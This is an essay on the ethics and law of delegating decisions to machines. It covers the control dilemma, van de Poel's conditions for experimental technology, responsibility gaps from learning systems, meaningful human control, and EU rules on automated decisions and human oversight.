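Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. He finds out too late that they were wrong. Samuel's explanation of his own program even supports Wiener. According to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), Samuel said the program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Nobody could check that analysis before the program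 made its move. Samuel's reply is more useful about blame, since people cannot excuse themselves by blaming the machine if the intentions are the programmer's. Both men could be right, because people can be responsible for a machine that they are too slow to correct.

Wiener thought similar problems arise when a process is much slower than the people involved in it. He described the development of science as a process in which 50 years are like a day in a person's life, so each scientist sees only a small part of it. The effects of delegating decisions may be just as slow. According to Burck, one of the main fears of the time was that computers' neat decisions would tempt people to stop making important decisions themselves, including moral ones. If that happened over thirty years, the change in any one year would be too small to show up in an annual report.

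### The control dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the best-known version of this problem, the control dilemma. By the time people know what a technology does to society, so much may depend on it that it is hard to change. The dilemma applies to slow technologies as well as fast ones.

The benefits agency could learn how a rule in its program affects people only after the rule has become hard to change. Before launch, a programmer can rewrite a matching rule in an afternoon, but nobody knows how it will affect people with irregular earnings. Three years later the agency knows, but by then it has dismissed its caseworkers, its records are in a format only the program uses, and the government has already spent the expected savings.

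Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better foresight. The Human Genome Project, for example, had an accompanying programme on its ethical, legal and social implications. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, approves of foresight but thinks it will always miss things. Regulators who rely only on proven effects overlook those not yet proven, and regulators who take precautions can guard only against disasters that somebody has thought of.

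He adds that foresight can direct attention to dramatic but improbable scenarios. One example is "grey goo", in which tiny robots copy themselves until they consume all the matter on the planet. Eric Drexler, who came up with this scenario, later admitted it was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

Van de Poel's alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, monitor its effects and use what people learn to improve it. The philosopher Karl Popper had recommended reforming society in small steps for similar reasons. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that people usually know too little to plan rationally on a large scale, and do best to take limited steps and learn from their errors. This approach is meant to keep the technology easy to change, so that people can still use the knowledge when it arrives, but it does not make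 the early effects easier to predict. It helps much less with the irreversible side effects that Weizenbaum feared.

A technology may also be well tested in one respect and experimental in another. Van de Poel observes that people have run nuclear power stations for more than fifty years, but that this is very little experience of storing waste that must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, an agency might know how often its program matches the wrong wages to a claimant but know nothing about how it would cope after ten years without caseworkers.

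### Asking the public for consent

The idea that societies experiment on themselves is older than computers. The American philosopher John Dewey called the introduction of a policy a kind of experiment. Albion Small, a Chicago sociologist, said in 1921 that social scientists, unlike laboratory scientists, mostly had their experiments arranged for them.

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983). In 1994 Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments", mainly because the risks of new technologies are unpredictable and many become known only through use. A European expert group warned in 2007 of serious ethical problems if citizens are routinely enrolled "in experiments which are not called by name".

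Doctors normally have to get informed consent from anyone they experiment on, and Martin and Schinzinger thought engineers should do the same. But engineers often cannot identify everyone a new technology will affect. For these cases, Martin and Schinzinger proposed a form of proxy consent with two requirements. Someone must widely publish the information a rational person would need, in a form people can understand. A group that represents many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk must then consent on their behalf.

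Van de Poel doubts that this works. If every member of the group must agree, one person can block a technology that would greatly benefit everyone else. If a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented. The information people need to give informed consent may also not exist. A patient in a drug trial can usually learn the possible side effects, if not their exact likelihood, but some effects of a new technology are completely unknown.

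Consent also works differently when people share a risk. Someone worried about nanoparticles in sunscreen can buy another brand without affecting anyone else's choice. But a nuclear meltdown endangers a whole region, so one resident can refuse the risk only if the plant stays closed for everyone. Requiring every resident's consent would therefore let any one of them block the plant.

The argument that people cannot be asked for consent is strong for power stations but weaker for many automated decisions. The benefits agency knows every claimant's name and address, and it could let a program decide one claimant's case while an official decides another's. It could therefore ask each claimant for consent. That consent might not be free, however, since someone who needs the money for this month's rent may agree to anything that sounds quicker.

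### How van de Poel derives his conditions

Van de Poel therefore looks for the moral principles behind informed consent and the other rules of medical research. He uses four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made standard in medical ethics. Non-maleficence means not doing harm, beneficence means doing good, and respect for autonomy means respecting people's ability to make their own choices. Justice covers fair shares of benefits and risks, fair procedures, and protection for vulnerable people.

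To check that these four are enough, he went through three sets of rules on research with human subjects: the Nuremberg Code (written after the Second World War in response to Nazi experiments), the Helsinki Declaration, and the main article of the American regulations known as the Common Rule. He labelled each provision with the principle or principles that justified it. The four principles covered almost everything, with the main exception being two provisions about who must ensure that the other rules are followed, which he labelled "responsibility". The Nuremberg Code had no specific rules on justice, so he suggests that even the basic principles of research ethics may develop over time.

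He then grouped similar rules and asked whether each made sense outside medicine. Some needed little change. The Nuremberg Code forbids an experiment if researchers could get the knowledge another way, and he likewise requires people to use other reasonable ways of learning about a technology before introducing it. He had to weaken others. Medical rules require a study's benefits to outweigh its risks, but nobody can compare benefits and risks that are still unknown, so he requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit to society. His final list has sixteen conditions.

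| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | 1. Use other reasonable ways of learning about risks and benefits first. 2. Monitor data and risks, with attention to privacy. 3. Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment. 4. Contain risks as far as is reasonably possible. 5. Scale up deliberately, to avoid large-scale harm and learn more. 6. Keep the set-up flexible and avoid becoming locked into the technology. 7. Do not weaken people's ability to cope with surprises. |
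| Beneficence and responsibility | 8. Have reasonable grounds to expect social benefits. 9. Make clear who is responsible for setting up, running, monitoring, evaluating, changing and stopping the experiment. |
| Respect for autonomy | 10. Inform the people affected. 11. Get approval from democratically legitimate bodies. 12. Let those affected influence the experiment. 13. Let them withdraw. |
| Justice | 14. Leave vulnerable people out, give them extra protection, or make sure that they particularly benefit. 15. Share hazards and benefits fairly. 16. Reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it. |

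Van de Poel intends each condition on the list as a moral obligation that a stronger moral reason can override, not as a checklist item. He expects people to revise the list as they gain experience with it. He thinks that claiming a list could settle every case without public debate would be as arrogant as the predictions he criticises.

### The conditions in a benefits agency

Suppose the agency wants a program to decide all of its 100,000 cases a year. It can begin without risk to anyone by running the program on old files and comparing the results with what officials decided. This would satisfy the first condition, but the agency would learn little about how claimants respond to the program's letters or whether the officials' decisions were right.

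Once the program is deciding real cases, the agency has to monitor who its mistakes affect as well as how many it makes. If the program made fewer mistakes than officials but made all of them on claimants with irregular earnings, an agency that monitored only the total would report a success. To see the problem, it would have to count mistakes separately for different groups. That means keeping more information about people's lives, so van de Poel's mention of privacy is important here.

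Scaling up gradually would make the same problem much less harmful. If the agency began with 1,000 typical cases, about 100 would involve irregular earnings. The program would get 40 of these wrong, whereas officials would have got about 6 wrong. Officials who decided those cases again would notice the difference. Wrong decisions would have harmed 40 people, compared with 4,000 if the agency had moved everyone to the program for a year.

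A small trial would still miss rare mistakes. If a program makes a disastrous error in one case out of every 50,000, there is only about a 2% chance of seeing one in the first 1,000 cases. Other problems arise only at full scale. A tribunal that easily handles 40 extra appeals may be unable to keep up with 4,000. So the agency has to keep monitoring after a successful trial and should increase the number of cases in several steps.

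The agency can stop the program only if it still has enough trained caseworkers to take the cases back, and paying them uses up some of the savings that made the program attractive. It must also be willing to stop, which is harder to guarantee because the managers who would have to admit failure are often the ones who promised success. The agency could make stopping more likely by publishing a limit before it begins. For instance, it could commit to suspending the program if any large group's error rate rises to twice what it was under officials.

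Van de Poel's framework replaces individual consent with democratic approval. A parliament could vote on the program after a public debate, but most voters may never claim this benefit. They could approve a system that saves them money but harms a few thousand other people. Van de Poel acknowledges the danger of a tyranny of the majority and relies on the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice to limit it.

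A right to withdraw would let any claimant ask for an official, rather than the program, to decide her case. The agency would have to offer that decision within a reasonable time, because the right means little if the official takes six months and the program takes a day. But for shared risks, withdrawal raises the same difficulty as consent. A man who lives beside a nuclear plant can withdraw only by moving house, and a pedestrian can withdraw from a city's trial of self-driving cars only by staying indoors. Van de Poel does not explain what withdrawal would mean in such cases. The right probably has to be given up there, which makes approval, protection and compensation more important.

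Compensation should cover more than the money the agency wrongly took. If a woman borrowed at high interest to pay a false debt, refunding only the debt leaves her worse off than before. No payment fully makes up for losing a home or a year with one's children, and failed benefit systems have caused losses that no agency could undo. But a duty to compensate still gives the agency a reason to keep the trial small.

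### Who the experimenter is

Rules for medical experiments are written for cases where a researcher runs the experiment, but van de Poel accepts that a new technology often has no such person. Engineers, companies and governments each do part of the work, and he suggests that in some cases society as a whole may be the experimenter.

The comparison with a laboratory is weakest here, because nobody stands outside the benefits system and controls the conditions, as a researcher usually does in a laboratory. Officials invent ways round a program they distrust, and claimants learn which words cause delays and avoid them. The experiment also changes the behaviour of the minister who could end it, since she may come to depend on the savings.

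Van de Poel responds by requiring a clear division of responsibilities. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, his condition requires clarity about who has each responsibility but does not specify who should have it. A responsibility is useful only if the person who has it also has the information and the power to carry it out. Suppose the program's supplier sees the error logs, the agency sends the letters and the ministry controls the budget. They could agree in writing that the supplier monitors, the agency evaluates and the ministry decides whether to stop. Every task would have an owner, but the program might still run for months after it should have stopped, because the ministry never sees the logs.

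Saying that society is experimenting on itself makes it too easy to overlook the people who made the choices. Somebody signed the order to move 100,000 cases to a program on the first of April, and others could have refused to supply the program or to pay for it. The people who can start, change or stop the program are the closest to being its experimenters, even if none of them controls all its effects. When they also gain from it, there is a strong case for giving someone independent the power to stop it too.

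### Objections to the framework

Van de Poel argues that introducing a new technology is already an experiment in practice, because unexpected effects are likely, and that people should make it a more deliberate and responsible one. A scientist might object that an experiment tests a hypothesis, usually by comparing a treated group with an untreated one, and that a company releasing a product does neither. Van de Poel replies that he means learning by trial and error, not testing hypotheses.

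This reply justifies the moral comparison, because people exposed to unknown risks need protection whether or not anyone has a hypothesis. But learning is harder than it suggests. If the agency moves every case to the program and mistaken debts rise by a fifth, nobody can tell whether the program or a change in the job market was responsible. Changing the program every month, as trial and error encourages, makes it even harder to tell what effect each version had. The agency could often avoid these problems by assigning cases at random to the program or to officials at first, and by keeping each version unchanged long enough to measure its effects. American researchers did something like this between 1968 and 1982, when they tested income support policies, using control groups as far as possible.

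Other critics may find the conditions too vague or too demanding. Much depends on what is "reasonable", and the conditions can conflict, but the list does not rank them. If the agency protects people with irregular earnings by leaving them out of the trial, it will not discover that the program gets 40% of their cases wrong until it extends the program to them. It would be better to include a few of them and have an official check each decision before it takes effect. The framework permits this, since extra protection is one of its options, but someone has to work out that it is the right option here.

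In Philosophical Disquisitions, Danaher raises related doubts about whether some conditions are essential and whether others can be dropped for the sake of progress. He also wonders whether anyone will apply the framework to the latest social networking app, because the market has largely decided which digital technologies are acceptable. In 2016, he thought self-driving cars were perhaps the only area where developers were clearly taking an incremental approach, arguably because the dangers were so obvious. A wrong letter from a benefits office is much less visible than a car crash, so public pressure alone may not make an agency equally careful.

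The word "experiment" could also become an excuse. An agency might call its first year a pilot and describe the wrongful debts as lessons. In medicine, calling something an experiment adds to the researcher's duties: she needs a written plan and approval from an ethics committee, and she must let her subjects leave. An agency that uses the word without accepting similar duties misuses the comparison. The problem also arises in deliberate experiments, some of which have been run on people who never agreed to them.

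Delay is a more difficult problem, because it can also lead to deaths. Suppose a diagnostic program would prevent 200 deaths a year if every hospital used it. If it were tested for two years without being used on patients, 400 people would die whom it could have saved. But if the program were worse than doctors and caused 300 additional deaths a year, introducing it everywhere and noticing after two years would lead to 600 additional deaths. Using it in a tenth of hospitals for those two years would reduce the 600 to 60, but if the program worked, it would prevent only 40 of the 400 deaths. A shorter trial in more hospitals would miss fewer preventable deaths if the program worked, but could cause more deaths if it didn't.

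Van de Poel's list gives little help with this choice. Seven of its conditions are about preventing harm from the technology, and none directly covers the harm that continues without it. The Helsinki Declaration allows doctors to try an unproven but promising treatment when no effective one exists. Van de Poel includes that rule in his survey of the medical codes but has no equivalent for technology. Adding one would make his framework fairer. The rule would apply to a dying patient whom no existing treatment can help, and perhaps to defendants who are in jail only because judges predict badly. It would hardly apply to a benefits agency whose officials already decide most cases correctly and whose main reason for hurrying is to save money.

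## Whether learning machines leave nobody to blame

Van de Poel wants somebody to be in charge of starting, monitoring and stopping every experiment with a new technology. But even if those people do their jobs well, a machine might still hurt someone. Some philosophers argue that when this happens with a machine that learns as it works, it may be unfair to blame anybody.

Suppose a hospital lets a program decide the order in which doctors see patients in its emergency department. The program keeps learning from what happens to the patients. During a flu epidemic it learns that people who complain only of tiredness can usually wait, because most of them turn out to have flu. Then a man with diabetes comes in feeling tired. He is having a heart attack, which in people with diabetes sometimes causes no chest pain. He waits five hours, and his heart never fully recovers. No programmer wrote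 a rule about tired patients, and nobody at the hospital knew that the program had learned one.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary machines, where whoever has control takes the blame. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. Sometimes common knowledge takes the place of a manual. If a man burns down his house with a candle, people blame him, but if the candle explodes, they blame its maker.

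His argument about learning machines has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to blame someone for harm only if they had enough control over what caused it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act otherwise.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns during use cannot predict its behaviour well enough to control it.
3. Therefore, it is unfair to blame them for harm that this behaviour causes.

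Hardly anyone thinks it makes sense to blame the machine, so nobody is left to blame. Matthias did not think people could avoid this problem by giving up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis.

Most of his paper defends the premise about prediction by describing how programmers have gradually lost control. If they write a program line by line, they can find and correct every error. With an expert system, they may not know how the program will search through its rules, but they can still read and change the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can interpret directly, so people have to infer what it knows by testing it. If the network continues to learn during use, those tests go out of date.

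A machine that learns by trial and error will make errors. Matthias imagined a program that runs the lifts in an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, it should learn to keep empty lifts waiting there, and afterwards it has to unlearn this. If an executive waits half an hour for a lift and misses an important meeting, the maker may be able to prove that the program will eventually minimise waiting times, but could not have predicted this delay. Having a person check every decision often defeats the purpose of using the machine. For example, Matthias describes a program that detects lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, which nobody would need if a pathologist could check every result.

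The argument depends on what people must be able to predict to be blamed. The hospital could have known that a program which keeps changing would sometimes make the wrong patient wait, even if it could not have known that this man would be the one. Matthias dismissed such general knowledge because statistics about how lifts usually perform do not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But blame rarely requires anyone to foresee the exact event. A driver who speeds past a school is to blame for hitting a child even though she could not have known which child. Matthias also conceded in a footnote that a maker might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

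### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that people would normally call a war crime. He considered the programmer, the commander and the machine, and rejected each. Oimann and Tollon (2025) describe his reasons in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*.

The programmer has an excuse because a weapon that learns may act on its own experience as much as on its original program. Sparrow thought it wrong to hold programmers responsible for outcomes "they could neither control nor predict". The commander's orders influence the weapon but do not determine which targets it selects. The machine could be responsible only if it had inner states as complex as a human's and could express them in ways that made moral demands on people.

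Matthias and Sparrow identified much the same gap in responsibility but drew opposite conclusions. Matthias expected people to keep using learning machines and wanted morality and law to adapt. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for the killing, and concluded that armies should not use weapons when nobody would be responsible for the deaths they cause. Unlike the argument from dignity, his objection would no longer apply if there were someone to hold responsible.

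Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replied that the military chain of command solves the problem by dividing responsibility. One officer might answer for sending the weapon into a city, and another for the limits on what it may attack. This is a reasonable description of how armies work, and it keeps investigators from looking only at whoever switched the weapon on. But if every officer in the chain did their job properly, dividing responsibility among them does not make any of them blameworthy.

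### Blame for choosing the machine

Perhaps the wrong is using an unpredictable machine at all. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that a properly trained commander can be to blame for knowingly sending an unpredictable weapon on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. They say the same of a car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict what it will do. According to Oimann and Tollon, Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that even if a commander has no control over a particular harm, he controls the risk of it.

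This is a strong reply to Sparrow's excuse for the commander. It would also apply to the hospital's director if she had ignored a warning that the program would keep changing. But taking a risk is not always wrong. Suppose 10 patients a year waited dangerously long when nurses decided the order, and only 6 do with the program. If the director learned this from a careful trial and had someone review the program's changes every week, she seems to have chosen well. The man with the damaged heart may then have nobody to blame. The reply makes the gap smaller, but a gap remains when the risk was worth taking and people took proper care.

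Simpson and Müller accept that some such gaps will remain. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Simpson and Müller compare learning machines with bridges, which occasionally collapse without anyone being to blame. People accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would allow a new technology to fail in this way if it reduced both the total risk and the risk to each person, and if its makers kept failures as rare as was technically feasible.

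Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that people know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge but dispute what it means for a learning machine. They also worry that a standard of technical feasibility would let engineers decide when engineers are to blame. Courts similarly used to rely on doctors' opinions when judging medical negligence, but have been moving away from doing so. The hospital faces this problem when it decides whether weekly reviews are enough. The company's engineers can explain what daily reviews would involve, but they should not have the final say on how much risk patients must accept. These objections are a good reason to set the standard publicly and in advance, but they don't show that someone is to blame whenever a machine that meets the standard fails.

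### Too many responsible people

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm by AI usually leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability. He thinks people owe an answer for a harm, even if they are not at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. He is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to call it bad luck and drive on. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear from the driver what happened, what care he took, and that he recognises what they have lost. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. A father who fails to take his children to the beach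 today has a reason to take them tomorrow or, if he can't, to make it up to them or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, so the next best thing he can do includes answering to the parents.

Kiener applies this to a self-driving car that crashes in fog. The software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up, and the owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software's error nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Like Ladd, Kiener thinks one person's part does not excuse another's, so the engineer and the owner must both answer for the crash. In the hospital case, the engineers, the testers, the director and perhaps the officials who approved the program would all owe the patient an answer.

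One objection is that he still has nobody to blame. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if people lack something they need. People don't mind that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example. Kiener thinks that if people reliably answered for the harm they contributed to, it would be unclear why anyone would also need to blame them, unless their answers revealed a fault.

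Kiener's reply addresses only part of Matthias's argument, since Matthias could be right about blame even if many people owe answers. Matthias also counted being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs as a form of responsibility, and Kiener does answer him on that point. An engineer who is not at fault can still say what she was trying to do and what precautions she took, even if she cannot predict what the program will do.

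Kiener admits that his view creates a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few people is arbitrary. The patient might learn very little from forty people who each told him they had done their best. The hospital could often avoid the dilemma by answering first. Starting with the hospital is not arbitrary, since it chose the program and can demand records from the company.

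### Taking responsibility without fault

People can also volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have argued that a suitably placed person can become responsible for something by declaring that they are. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest arranging this in advance by giving someone a prestigious office on condition that they accept responsibility for what an unpredictable machine does. For example, before the program starts, the hospital's medical director might sign a statement that she will answer for every patient the program makes wait too long.

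The main objection is that people can't become responsible just by saying they are. Kiener now replies that the volunteer was already answerable, along with many others. By stepping forward, she lets people hold her answerable without treating her unfairly.

This works well for duties such as explaining, apologising and resigning, but badly for guilt. If an innocent woman offers to go to prison for her brother's crime, her offer does not make her a criminal, and a court that accepted it would punish the wrong person. A signed statement cannot make the medical director guilty of the man's injury either, though it can give her new duties that she may later neglect.

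### Whether a gap would be so bad

Some philosophers think people worry too much about responsibility gaps, or that gaps can even be useful. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) argues that these gaps are sometimes welcome because moral choices are often tragic. If two patients need the last intensive-care bed, any choice will sacrifice something important, and whoever makes it may feel guilty for years. Delegating the choice to another person only moves that burden. Danaher thinks delegating it to a machine could lighten it, but only if people accept that nobody is then responsible in the usual way.

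The argument is humane when the options are equally bad and everyone has agreed beforehand how to choose. A lottery could spare the doctor in the same way. The argument is much weaker if the program follows a policy that somebody should defend, such as favouring younger patients. The doctor would feel better, but the older patient would lose the chance to question the policy. Seeing the man with the heart attack sooner would have been plainly right, so his case did not involve a tragic choice.

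Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that responsibility gaps arise but denies that AI created them or made them worse. She thinks practices of blame were already deeply flawed and can cause harm, and that people should worry more about how moral decisions are made and about the people and agendas behind the machines. People may still want someone to suffer for a serious wrong. In 2016 Danaher warned of a "retribution gap", in which people find no proper target for this desire and lose trust in the law. Gogoshin replies that justice need not involve retribution.

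Even someone who rejects retribution can see a practical use for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm. Fines and inspections could provide some of that incentive, but inspectors would have to find the careless work first. Colleagues who blame one another for cutting corners may notice it sooner.

### Four gaps

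Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think much of the dispute comes from treating several problems as one. They distinguish four responsibility gaps, each of which can arise in the hospital.

| Gap | What is missing | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom it is fair to blame for a wrong | Everyone has an excuse, because nobody could tell that the program had started sending tired patients to the back of the queue. |
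| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The doctor who finally treats the man cannot tell him why he waited. |
| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain and justify their conduct to a public forum | Managers cannot tell a parliamentary committee how the hospital ranks patients, because the company keeps the method secret. |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | The engineers think their job is to shorten the average wait, and nobody thinks it is theirs to check what the program learns in an epidemic. |

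Machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. The company's secrecy would prevent managers from answering to parliament even if the program were simple and never learned anything. Some gaps would also remain if the program's decisions could be explained, because the explanation might reveal the rule about tired patients only after the man's heart attack, and only to an expert.

Closing the gap in active responsibility can also help close the gap in blame. The hospital reduces the first gap if it makes a particular doctor responsible for checking each week what the program has learned, and gives her time to do it. If she then skips the checks and a patient is harmed as a result, there is somebody to blame. Some harms may seem to be nobody's fault only because nobody was given the duty to prevent them.

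### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control as a remedy. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and they use a version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed in 2018. Its two conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and organisations.

The tracking condition requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do. That person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its behaviour, and be able to live up to that responsibility.

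Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A self-driving car in its own lane, with readable signs and fairly predictable traffic, might satisfy both without supervision. But having a person in the car is not enough. In 2018 an Uber test car in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors charged the operator on board. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that others had a kind of control too. Uber had chosen to use public roads to test features that were not yet safe, and Arizona's authorities had allowed this because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both therefore owed the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

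The hospital's doctors want the most dangerous conditions treated first. The program stopped responding to that reason when it learned that tired patients could wait, so the hospital fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition because nobody has all the necessary understanding. The engineers know how the program learns but little about diabetes, while the doctors know about heart attacks without chest pain but not that the program is changing its treatment of tired patients.

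The hospital could satisfy both conditions by stopping the program from learning while it is in use. Every month a doctor and an engineer could test a new version on rare, dangerous cases and decide together whether to adopt it. They still could not predict every decision, but they would understand the main risks and could reject a version. But the program would adapt more slowly to the next epidemic, so some patients might wait longer.

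The conditions leave open how much understanding is enough, and the same question made Matthias's premise about prediction hard to judge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also accept that some systems may fail the conditions, including some that reprogram themselves as they learn. Meaningful human control gives a reason not to use those machines, as Sparrow concluded about weapons, but it does not provide someone to blame for what they do.

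### Who pays

Matthias mostly discussed moral and legal responsibility together, but a gap in legal liability is much easier to close than a gap in moral blame. A parliament can make a company pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen, but this wouldn't make a careful engineer blameworthy for it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this kind of liability to software in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Makers of defective software, including AI, must pay for injuries, damage to property and the loss of personal data even if they were not at fault. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link once the person shows that it is likely. When courts decide whether a product is defective,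 they must also consider its ability to keep learning after its sale.

The man with the damaged heart might therefore have a claim against the company if the hospital bought a program that the new rules cover. One bad decision would not prove a defect, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The company might also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. This defence, which member states may restrict, is close to Matthias's excuse. The directive would not help a benefits claimant with a wrongful debt, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

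In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that do depend on fault. It would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence about high-risk systems and to link somebody's fault to what a system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on national law.

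Compensation matters a great deal to someone who can no longer work. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that a rich company may pay and continue as before, and that liability does nothing about risky conduct until somebody can prove harm.

### What would settle the dispute

Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older one about responsibility. On one view, people are responsible because they have capacities such as control and knowledge, and it is right to hold them responsible only if they have these. On the other, which descends from Peter Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the practice of holding people responsible, with its resentment and gratitude, determines who is responsible.

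Sparrow bases responsibility on people's capacities, so he holds nobody responsible if a machine deprives everyone of control. Himmelreich also bases it on capacities but thinks that control over a risk is enough. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh base responsibility on people's practices, which can adapt to new machines, and they see no responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who bases responsibility on practices and also believes in such gaps.

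Those who start from practices must explain when blame is fitting, since small children would not become responsible just because most people began blaming them as they blame adults. Those who start from capacities must say how much control is enough, which philosophers disagreed about long before there were learning machines. Oimann and Tollon suggest that a theory in which being responsible and holding someone responsible depend on each other might bring the two sides closer.

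More facts about machines cannot settle that disagreement, but they could show how often it matters in practice. Oimann and Tollon complain that participants in the debate have mostly discussed autonomous weapons and vehicles in general terms, without looking at what particular systems can do. Investigators could examine real accidents and ask whether anyone could have foreseen that kind of harm, whether anyone could have limited what the machine learned, and whether the risk was worth taking. If they nearly always found a skipped test or an ignored warning, philosophers on both sides could agree that somebody was to blame. If they often found that people had been careful and the risks were reasonable, societies would have to decide whether an explanation and compensation are enough for the victims.

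## Whether a person in the loop really decides

Many organisations try to keep somebody responsible by having the machine recommend and a person decide, which is called keeping a "human in the loop". The benefits office keeps its program, but an official must approve each demand for repayment before it goes out. If a demand is wrong, the woman who receives it can find out who approved it.

The official makes the decision herself if she reads the file and would refuse to sign a demand that looked wrong, but her signature mostly hides the fact that the program is deciding if she approves 300 demands in a morning.

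### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

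In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made it harder to avoid the rule by relying on the word "solely". The word seems to offer an easy exemption because a person usually makes the final decision. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors behind it and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

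The judges saw that this would leave her with nobody to ask, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the lender could not explain a score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it. They held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful, even if nobody complains, unless one of the exceptions applies.

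This is a sensible test because it depends on what people do with a score rather than who signs the letter. The judges relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse almost every applicant whose score is too low (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

A high rate of agreement does not prove that people have stopped thinking. Suppose a program is right in 96% of cases. An official who checks every file and always gets the answer right will agree with it 96% of the time, while one who checks nothing will agree 100% of the time. They differ only in the 4% of cases where the program is wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which those are.

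The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an organisation could then use a fully automated decision for a contract even if a person could have made it. Data protection authorities want the article to remain a ban in principle. An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council has since agreed its negotiating position, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026), but the changes are not yet law.

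The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems as well as their use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's rule on human oversight, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret and reverse their output, and stop them. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a system identifies people at a distance, for example from their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

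*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the agency using the system decides how many files an official must finish in an hour. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have also postponed the relevant duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

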